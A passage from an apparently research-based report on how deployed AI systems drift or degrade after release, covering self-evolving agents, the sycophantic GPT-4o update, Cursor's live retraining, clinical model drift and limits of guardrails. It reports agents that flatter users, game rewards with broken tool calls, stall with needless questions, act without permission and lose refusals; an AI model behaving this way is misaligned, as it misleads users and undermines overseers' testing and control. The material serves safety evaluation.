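Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Its parameters never changed. They then gave the agent 160 requests for malicious programs, first without those strategies in its input and then with them.

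The agent refused 99.4% of the harmful requests without the memory and 54.4% with it. Successful attacks, meaning requests the agent fulfilled, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, or from one request to 33. With the memory, the agent neither refused nor fulfilled another 40 requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in successful attacks.

A second experiment looked at agents that learn what pleases people. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history led the agent to reassure a patient who had been shot and suggest deep breathing. Leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a well-rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases, but none did so without the history.

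The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the 60% measures how models respond to a misleading record, not how often real customers would produce one.

In a more realistic version, a model played the customers of a service agent for 100 rounds, and the researchers asked the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. The measurements are coarse, since each answer moves the result by ten percentage points. Still, the logs show the kind of accident described in the invented example above, and a shop that stopped testing after round 50 would have missed it.

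### Self-training, tools and workflows

Some agents change the model itself. In the Absolute Zero method, a model sets itself coding problems, checks its solutions by running them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues found that models trained this way gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, although their training data contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent learned to operate a computer by practising what it had recently got wrong. It began to follow harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it stopped avoiding phishing sites.

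A gradual decline is easier to catch than a sudden one, because a developer who tests every ten steps gets several warnings. Repairing the damage is harder than catching it. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tries to prevent the damage instead, by limiting how much self-training can change the parts of the network that matter for safety.

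Agents that write their own tools can carry a mistake from one task to the next. In 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the program it wrote. It then received a similar task with a trap, such as an archive with a file path designed to reach outside the chosen folder. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The saved tool was faulty in about half of these, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

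The agents did even worse with other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular projects, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of them. An instruction to assess each project's safety raised that to 69.0%. This weakness doesn't depend on anything the agent has learned, so an ordinary test before release can find it.

Shao and colleagues ran a program that searched for better workflows for a coding agent. The agent began with a single step that wrote an answer, and the winning workflow wrote three answers and chose among them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The researchers found that the choosing step favoured detailed answers, which could be the most harmful ones.

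Simple arithmetic may explain much of this. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of refusing, the attempts are independent, and the last step prefers any answer to a refusal, the whole agent refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048.

That is close to the observed 5.6%, although three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. The design gave the model three chances to agree to the request, so the rate could have risen without the model becoming less cautious.

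Short instructions repaired some of the damage. For the memory, the instruction was to treat past experience as a reference, not a rule. For the workflow, it was to pay attention to safety at the choosing step.

| What the researchers measured | Before the change | After the change | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with a memory: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with a memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
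| The 40 cases: unsafe answers, average over models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| New workflow: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

### Did the learning cause the harm?

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEABench* that comparing agents before and after learning can't show that learning caused a particular failure. The agent might have failed by chance, or because its memory made the model's input longer, whatever the memory contained.

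A separate team, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), largely ruled out the second explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones. The attack success rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. For GPT-4o on a web-browsing benchmark, it rose from 37% to 51%, but only to 38% when the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length.

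The effect was often much smaller than in Shao and colleagues' coding experiment. On one of the three benchmarks, attack success rose by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. Part of the increase also came from agents becoming more competent. Zhao and colleagues read through cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases on household tasks, depending on the model, the agent had been safe only because it got the output format wrong, and experience then taught it the format. A test before release would have counted those formatting errors as safe behavior.

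Storing examples of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. If a shop fills its agent's memory with refused refunds, the agent might also refuse customers with valid claims.

Das and colleagues simulated a personal assistant with a fictional user's emails, calendar and finances. They paired each learning agent with one that did not learn and gave both the same later tasks. The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the others failed none. In one case, an agent had rewritten a tool that removed private details by default so that it removed them only on request.

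The zero is partly a result of the method, an automatic search for tasks on which the learning agent failed and its partner did not. Across all 3,435 tasks the search tried, the learning agents failed 32% and their partners 24%. These rates are better evidence of the size of the effect, but they are still not estimates for ordinary use, because the search kept moving towards tasks likely to cause failures. On the 720 tests, the learning agents also completed more tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%, which is why people want agents to learn.

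Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, show how easily drift can look like a bad effect of memory. They ran an email assistant on an Enron employee's mailbox from the months before the energy company collapsed. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they also accumulated for an assistant without memory, because the emails themselves were changing.

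To separate the two effects, the researchers froze a copy of an agent's memory after every 200 tasks and put the same 40 questions to each copy. They counted a failure only if the agent answered safely without a memory and the unsafe content came from the stored material. In simulated medical and university offices, the failure rate rose to 30–50% for some types of memory, many of which searched the agent's whole history for related material or summarised it. In one example, two employees were due severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000. The memory recorded these amounts as a range, and the agent promised a third employee £20,000.

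With a memory that kept mainly recent events, the failure rate stayed at about 10–20% however long the agent had worked. So having a memory doesn't by itself cause the harm, and a designer can reduce it by letting the agent forget older events. The rates are high because the researchers chose questions that had already caused failures in a pilot. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) likewise cautions that research on memory risks doesn't establish how common such failures are in systems people use.

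### Do newer models do better?

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the 40 cases to 11 newer models. The report shares several authors with the original study, so it is not an independent check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields. The table shows the range for the other ten.

| Field | Unsafe without a history | Unsafe with a history | With a warning about memories |
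|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% | 0–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% | 70–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% | 30–80% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% | 0–60% |

The result was clearest in the service cases, where nearly every answer became unsafe once the model had a history. The sales cases are less convincing because the models often failed them without any history. Shao and colleagues had found no such failures. Either the newer models behave differently or the answers were judged differently. Liu and colleagues used only a language model as judge, while Shao and colleagues also used a person.

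Despite its clean record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused tools unsafely in 40% of Liu and colleagues' tool cases. In Zhao and colleagues' web tests, its attack success rate rose from 17% to 22% after it gained experience. A team that tested only one kind of learning could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

Liu and colleagues also report that no model failed the tool cases before it could learn. However, their measure counts only failures that involve a stored tool, so an agent without stored tools always scores zero. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether writing a new tool each time would have been safer.

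The warnings cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in customer service. Two other models did worse in sales with the warning than without it. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) had more success with a tool that lets an agent correct its memory. They planted misleading memories and asked questions on subjects such as health and finance. One Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 76.9% of the first questions. A safety instruction lowered that to 49.1%, and adding the correction tool lowered it to 20.4%. On tasks that required the agent to use software, the same measures lowered the rate only from 77.1% to 69.5%.

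### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a widely used product came from a model that its developer trained on users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

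OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment to support it.

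Before release, OpenAI tested the update with fixed sets of questions, safety evaluations, hands-on trials by experts and a small A/B test. The results on the fixed sets generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

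The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. The shop would have the same problem if it judged the refund agent by its ratings after the agent had learned that refunds raise them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, at a time when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its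 first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability could now block a model's release even when its metrics were good. It also planned to give its experts' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

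OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, so the company knew the requirement and could have tested for it. Experts who tested the model before release were also uneasy about it, but the company overruled them. The case therefore doesn't prove that testing before release can't work. But public use exposed within days what the planned measurements had missed, and OpenAI could limit the damage because it still had the old version.

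### Products that learn from live use

Some companies now make such updates several times a day. The Tab model in Cursor, a code editor, suggests the next change as a programmer types. The company trains the model on which suggestions users accept or reject and releases new versions throughout the day. In March 2026, it described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent. According to a summary by daily.dev, Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model and can release a new version every five hours.

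Each version of Composer must pass CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, and other quality checks before it goes live, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*. In effect, Cursor runs a short round of pre-release testing several times a day. The process brought modest improvements, with users keeping the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sending 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

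It also produced two unwanted behaviours in live use. Composer learned to make broken tool calls, which avoided a negative reward, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Evidently the checks had not stopped either behaviour from reaching users. Cursor says it caught such behaviour through monitoring and then changed the reward.

Frequent replacement limits the evidence about any one version, but this may not matter much for a popular product. The Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even a version that lasted only an hour would receive about 17 million. The weak point is the oracle, the means of judging whether a suggestion is correct. A programmer who accepts a suggestion may not notice that it contains a fault, and an edit that looks good within the hour may fail weeks later. Tests within a five-hour cycle can't capture that later failure, however many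 users the product has.

Memories can change even faster. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, with access to files and other programs. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes how OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files, which the user or the agent can edit. When a new session starts, the contents of those files become part of the model's input. Edits don't have to be tested before they take effect, so one unwise note can influence every later session.

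The agent may write the note when it isn't working for its user. OpenClaw can run background tasks at intervals, such as reading a social network. In controlled experiments on an older version, since changed, *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026) found that ordinary misinformation could enter the agent's memory this way and affect later tasks, even when nobody attacked the agent.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested OpenClaw and a similar platform with 20 routine programming tasks in which the agent might expose a password or key. They added up to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless conversation about software to the agent's memory. The agents exposed secrets more often as their memory grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the rate reached 10%, or two of the 20 tasks.

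Liu and colleagues found the opposite in a different setting. They let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite their own core instructions. When the researchers gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models, all four got better at resisting hidden malicious commands. For the weakest model, successful attacks fell from 16 of 30 to 10.

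The agent probably became safer because of what it had been reading, since about a third of the most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety. All four results come from one rewritten file, so they don't show that agents usually become safer there. But they do show that an agent can learn good habits nobody tested for, as well as bad ones.

Some users prevent an agent from changing part of itself. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran OpenClaw agents that could not edit the file describing their personality. This keeps one part of the tested agent fixed, but the rest of its memory can still change how it behaves.

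### An update can pass every test and still be worse

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how checking each update can fail. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that decide whether an action is allowed, mostly to make the programs run more efficiently. A new version had to pass a full set of tests before it could replace the old one.

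One way to save money was to look up a permission once and remember it until its version number changed. Programs that did this passed all the tests. After four rounds of editing, the researchers added a rule that let someone higher up withdraw a permission without changing the number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 then acted without permission. The original programs still worked because they looked up the permission every time.

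The original and edited programs had passed the same tests, but the edited ones relied on something the tests never varied. Editing for efficiency tends to favour such shortcuts, since a precaution that makes no difference in the tests looks like waste. But programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work instead, and those edited by a Qwen model remained correct.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues looked at what happens once a test has exposed the fault. The system chose which program to run from an archive, using each program's recorded test score. In 22 of 48 cases it kept running an unsafe program, although the archive always contained a correct one. The unsafe program's score was high because nobody had repeated its tests under the new rule. When the researchers updated the scores, all 48 systems chose programs that passed the expanded tests, but five of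 those programs failed separately written tests, three of them by acting without permission.

A system also needs something safe to run when every proposed replacement fails its tests. If it just keeps its current program, a known fault stays in use. Zhang and colleagues had the system return to an earlier version that passed the current tests, or pause if none did. In their main experiment, the programs that followed this rule ended up fully correct and still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests. That is encouraging for programs where a tester can mark every action as permitted or not. The shop could use the same rule for the code that blocks double refunds, but for the agent's replies it would first need a test that detects a bad refund even when the customer is pleased with it.

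## What happens when the system stays the same and its surroundings change?

The shop could avoid most of these problems by freezing its agent. If it wiped the memory after every conversation, kept one version of the language model and allowed no new tools, customers in October would get the same agent the shop tested in March. But the customers, the products and the law would still change, and a test result depends on them too. The gift-card promotion described earlier made failures almost 17 times as common without any change in the agent.

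### Three kinds of drift

Let x be an input, such as a refund request, and y the right answer to it, such as "refund" or "no refund". Drift can change P(x), how often each input occurs; P(y), how often each answer is the right one; or P(y ∣ x), how likely an answer is to be right for a given input.

| What changes | Example from the shop | Can the shop see it without knowing the right answers? |
|---|---|---|
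| P(x) | More customers ask about gift-card orders | Yes, by counting requests |
| P(y) | A faulty batch of kettles means that more requests deserve a refund | Only indirectly, from how often the agent grants refunds |
| P(y ∣ x) | A new law entitles customers to refunds that the old one did not | No |

The three are linked, because

P(y) = Σ P(y ∣ x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. P(y) can therefore change only if one of the other two does. It is still worth tracking separately, since a hospital may know how common a disease is without knowing exactly how each symptom relates to it.

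The names for these changes vary. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs or the answers and "concept drift" for a change in the link between them, but other researchers use "concept drift" for any resulting loss of performance.

A change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), may do no harm, because the system may handle the new inputs as well as the old ones. A change in P(y ∣ x), the relationship between inputs and correct answers, is more dangerous, because an answer that was right last month can be wrong today for the same input. Sometimes only the records change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors recorded sepsis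 more often when payment rules treated it differently from other causes of death. A model that predicts recorded diagnoses would then be wrong more often, even if the patients were no sicker than before.

### A screening tool that hasn't changed

Suppose a screening tool has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90% of people who have a disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of people who don't. If π is the share of people who have the disease, the share of alarms that are true is

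0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)).

At a prevalence of 10%, the tool raises 90 true alarms and 90 false ones per 1,000 people, so half of its alarms are true. If the prevalence falls to 2%, it raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% are true. A nurse who answers the alarms will think the tool has broken, but a developer who tracks only accuracy will see no change, because the tool still gives the right answer for 90% of people.

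The number of alarms does change, from 180 to 116 per 1,000 people, and the hospital can count them without knowing who is ill. If it assumes that the sensitivity and specificity still hold, it can calculate from the 116 alarms that prevalence is 2%. However, 116 alarms would also fit a prevalence that is still 10% and a tool that now detects only 26% of cases. In the first case, the hospital needs to be patient with false alarms, but in the second, the tool is missing about three in four sick people. The hospital has to examine some patients to find out which explanation is right.

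A change in prevalence can also make a model look worse than it is. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports two scores for a model that predicts which claims an insurer will refuse. PR-AUC, which depends on the share of flagged claims that are actually refused, was 0.881 over the first month of testing and 0.777 over twelve months, while the share of all claims that were refused fell from 45% to 33%. AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen refused claim above a randomly chosen accepted one, doesn't depend on prevalence and fell by only 0.035.

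### How quickly do fixed models get worse?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this across several industries. They paired each of 32 sets of dated records with four common types of model, giving 128 pairs. In 20,000 simulated releases, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a random later date. They divided its later error by its error at the time of training. Models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs.

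That figure mostly reflects flight delays and share prices, which were the subjects of 26 of the 32 data sets. Some models of patient traffic and weather stayed accurate for years. On one data set, a neural network did well for the first year and then began to fail, while a simpler model trained on the same data held steady.

A fixed model's average error depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and answers, so if the average really rises, something in that distribution must have changed. Vela and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift may trigger but can't fully explain. Their results do show that a developer can't tell from the visible drift in the data which model will fail, or when.

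In the best-known case of a model being withdrawn because of drift, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by the medical records software company Epic Systems in April 2020. The first COVID-19 patients had arrived three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting too many alerts. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a change in P(y ∣ x).

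Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the nurses' workload had grown. They compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. But the researchers didn't measure how many alerts were right. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have needed an alert. The counts therefore show that the patients had changed, but not that the model's predictions had become less accurate.

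More recent work measures accuracy directly. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody retrained them or changed their settings during that time. The study measured each system's AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, and its calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk, for example, turn out to have the outcome. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

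| What the system predicts | AUROC before release | AUROC from month 6 | Slope before release | Slope in months 0–5 | Slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

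In the first six months, AUROC fell by only 0.01 for the first three systems, but their calibration was already getting worse. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, so it can hold steady while the predicted risks become wrong. If every patient's true risk halves, the order of the patients stays the same, but each prediction is twice what it should be. A hospital that acts when predicted risk passes a threshold will then act on more patients than it should.

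Calibration fell most clearly when inputs such as recent vital signs or laboratory results were missing or late. The decline had little connection with changes in the patients' age and other characteristics. The hospital could see missing inputs at once, but it had to wait up to eight weeks to learn the true diagnosis in the specialist clinics. These are correlations from one organisation, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline, though a model's predictions could plausibly be wrong when a patient's latest blood test is missing.

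Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found a similar split between ranking and calibration. They trained a model on emergency visits to one Western Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The model ranked patients slightly better in the later years, with an average AUROC of 0.875 against 0.860. But a hospital wants such a model to forecast how many beds it will need, by adding up the patients' probabilities of admission. These forecasts were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, at a hospital that admitted roughly 62 patients a day.

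The model's error had been just 0.04 beds on data from its training years, but models usually fit their own training data best, so the variation between later quarters is better evidence of drift. Quarterly error ranged from 0.5 to 13.1 beds, and the worst deterioration came in early 2022, with the region's first big wave of COVID-19. Retraining every six months reduced the average error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. Even the retrained models' bed forecasts got worse over the six years, possibly because each retraining used all the earlier data, so the newest patients made up only a small part of it.

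### Models that held steady

Some models stay accurate for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used records from Hong Kong's public hospitals to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested them all on patients from 2018. Every model had an AUROC above 0.85, so the signs that someone may die in intensive care evidently don't change much in a decade. The model trained on ten-year-old data scored 0.852, the one trained on the previous year's data scored 0.878, and the best, trained on data from 2013, scored 0.881.

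However, this result concerns ranking, which also stayed accurate in Western Australia while the bed forecasts went wrong. A review, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), describes the same pattern in models that predict kidney injury. Over nine years, the models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but the risks they predicted matched actual outcomes less closely. A hospital that uses a model only to decide whom to see first can probably rely on it for longer than one that uses its probabilities to plan beds or set thresholds.

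Whether a decline matters also depends on how much harm the errors do. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010. Among 100 intensive-care patients from 2017–2019, the model missed about one more case of sepsis and raised about seven more false alarms than its earlier performance had suggested. Seven extra checks may be tolerable, but missing one more of the 11 patients with sepsis is serious.

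### Language models and the date of their training text

A language model learns from text collected up to some cutoff date. After that date, the right answer to the same question can change, which is a change in P(y ∣ x). *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a fact as drifted if the recorded answer at the model's cutoff differs from the recorded answer now, whether or not the model ever knew the old one. This distinguishes drift from simple ignorance, such as when a model names the wrong person for a post that hasn't changed hands since its cutoff.

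Models can be less accurate on newer material even before their training cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested several models on current medical guidelines and sorted the results by the guideline's year. Accuracy fell in a roughly straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. One likely reason is that newer guidelines have had less time to appear in other texts, so models see them less often in training. Part of this weakness is already present at release, so a developer can find it beforehand by sorting test questions by date.

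Test sets also become outdated. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models trained on text from different years predicted text from nearby years better than text from distant ones, and did worse on text from after their training year than on text from before it. The paper infers that recent evaluations may predict a model's near-future performance better than old ones. That is plausible, but predicting text is different from doing a job, and the way late parcels are handled may change more slowly than the news.

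A more capable model does not necessarily stay accurate for longer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, cites earlier experiments in which newer models were better overall but often declined faster on questions about the future. Access to current documents should help if the model looks things up when its memory is out of date.

A system can do worse on new data than in earlier tests for reasons other than drift. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes an agent that looks for side effects of treatment in clinical notes. It ran for three months in 2025 without influencing care and did somewhat worse on 884 new notes than in earlier tests on old ones. The researchers attribute this to changes in patients and in how doctors write notes. But developers often adjust a system until it does well on the old notes, and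 that alone would make it do better on them than on new ones.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A released system can also change its own surroundings. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants whom its model considers risky. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so more of these applicants default. No test on past loans could have measured this effect, because the bank set those interest rates without the model.

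The usual response is to retrain the model on new data, and sometimes that settles down. Suppose that 10% of a group of applicants would default at the normal interest rate, and that every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk. If pₜ is the prediction of the current model, the next one will learn

pₜ₊₁ = 0.10 + 0.5pₜ.

The first model, trained on old loans, predicts 10%, and 15% of the group default. The second, trained on those results, predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 0.10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20%. When the model predicts 20%, 20% of applicants default. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining would not change it.

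A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. This one predicts accurately, but twice as many people default as would have at the normal interest rate. A model that predicted no risk would have a lower average squared error, 0.10 instead of 0.16, because it would keep interest rates down and only 10% of people would default. The bank can't discover this by retraining, because retraining only fits the model to the conditions that the previous model created.

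In other cases retraining never settles. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) mentions navigation apps that direct drivers to the fastest route and so congest it. Suppose an app predicts whether a back road will be jammed, and everyone follows its advice. If the app predicts a clear road, all the drivers take that road and it jams. The retrained app predicts a jam, so the drivers stay away and the road is clear. The next version predicts a clear road again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues describe the same sequence in numbers, as 1, 0, 1, 0.

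The difference lies in how strongly the world reacts. In the loan example, a small change in the prediction causes a change half as large in the outcome, so the gap to the stable point halves each time. In the traffic example, a tiny change in the prediction around one half reverses the outcome completely. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining is sure to settle if

ε · β / γ < 1.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, can change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its lowest point. The proof also assumes that the world reacts only to the current model and always in the same way. Real borrowers remember last year's rates and lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to the model, so a bank can't easily check whether the condition holds.

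Feedback can also make a useful model look bad. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions turn out wrong. Similarly, a ward team that acts on a warning from Kopanitsa's intensive-care system may prevent the predicted transfer. The share of patients transferred stayed close to 9%, though, so prevented transfers are unlikely to explain most of the decline.

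### People who adapt on purpose

Some people deliberately change their behavior to get a particular answer from a system. A loan applicant, for example, may learn that their number of credit lines affects the score from a bank's model, and open or close some to raise it. The bank benefits if this also makes the applicant more likely to repay. If it doesn't, the number of credit lines becomes a less reliable predictor of repayment.

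An attacker searches for inputs on which the system fails. In the formula p = Σ P(x) · F(x), pre-release testing estimates the failure rate p for ordinary users. An attacker chooses P(x), the probability of each input, and can set it to 1 for a single failing input. If that failure is repeatable, a system that fails on one ordinary request in a million will then fail every time, so the earlier estimate does not predict its failure rate under attack.

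Developers try to prevent this with guardrails, which are rules, filters and other controls that block forbidden requests. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has proved a theorem about their limits. NIST's June 2026 announcement summarises it as showing that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, meaning every input written to get around them. The theorem itself, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; published in a journal in May 2026), is about proofs. For any program that checks statements about forbidden prompts, there is a true statement that it can never verify.

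Vassilev's argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev applies this to the statement that every program able to print a certain forbidden prompt is longer than n bits. For a large n, this is true of infinitely many prompts. But if the checker could verify it for even one, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of the statement for some prompt, then print that prompt. This program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement.

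One objection to applying this proof to guardrails is that the statement the checker can't verify concerns the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without any information about the programs that print it. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would also be impossible to evade, although it would make the system useless. NIST's broader conclusion therefore needs support from outside the proof, such as the enormous number of ways to phrase a request and the record of attacks so far. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. This is strong evidence about the agents that took part, but it doesn't show that every possible system must be as vulnerable.

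Even in its broad form, the result doesn't establish how many successful prompts exist, how hard they are to find or how much damage they can do. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to write such prompts, and that adding rules against newly discovered ones makes attacks harder. The practical aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have.

Testing before release gives only a rough idea of how close a developer is to that aim, because attackers can keep trying long after the testers stop. Suppose testers make 10,000 independent attempts in March and none succeeds. By the 3/p rule, the chance of success per attempt is then below about 0.0003, with 95% confidence. If attackers make a million similar attempts by October, that bound allows up to about 300 successes, and attackers who learn from their failures may do better.

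## How can a system be tested while it is in use?

After release, the shop's agent serves real customers, fills its memory and meets people who are trying to trick it. Field testing lets the shop check the agent in that state instead of guessing in March what that state will be. It is harder than laboratory testing because a test can disturb real customers, and real requests don't come with correct answers to check the agent's responses against. It is also suitable only for faults that the shop can tolerate discovering in use.

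### Where to run the test

Silva and colleagues distinguish three ways of testing in the field. Online testing uses the same copy of the system that serves users. Offline testing uses a separate copy in the production environment. Ex-vivo testing takes place in the developer's setting but uses data from the field. Of the 19 approaches in their survey, 15 use online testing.

To test its live agent, the shop could create a fictional customer with a fictional order, have a script ask for a refund and check whether any money moved. The tester wrote the request, so the oracle can be an exact expected result, as in τ-bench. Such a test can find faults that depend on the agent's current memory, the current version of the provider's model or a problem at the payment company. It can also do damage, because the fictional order may end up in the warehouse's queue and the test uses computing capacity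 that customers need.

Testing an adaptive system can also change it. If the agent saves each test conversation and its rating, a shop that tests it with a hundred unreasonable refund requests a day may teach it to grant them, or to recognise tests. The shop can stop the agent from saving anything during a test, but then the test doesn't cover the saving.

The surveyed approaches protect users in different ways. One runs its tests on phones in a separate profile, away from the user's own session. Another repeats only the tests for components that a change has affected. A third tests an outside service only when users have not used it enough lately to show how well it works. This would suit an alarm company that the health service rarely calls. The monitoring was barely noticeable in one case, but in another the tests slowed responses and the researchers could not prevent it.

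For an offline test, the shop copies the agent, including this morning's memory, and connects the copy to a duplicate database and a simulated payment tool that moves no money. Test conversations can't reach customers or alter the live memory. The oracle can be the same as before. However, the copy goes out of date as the live agent learns, and the simulated tool may not fail in the same ways as the real one.

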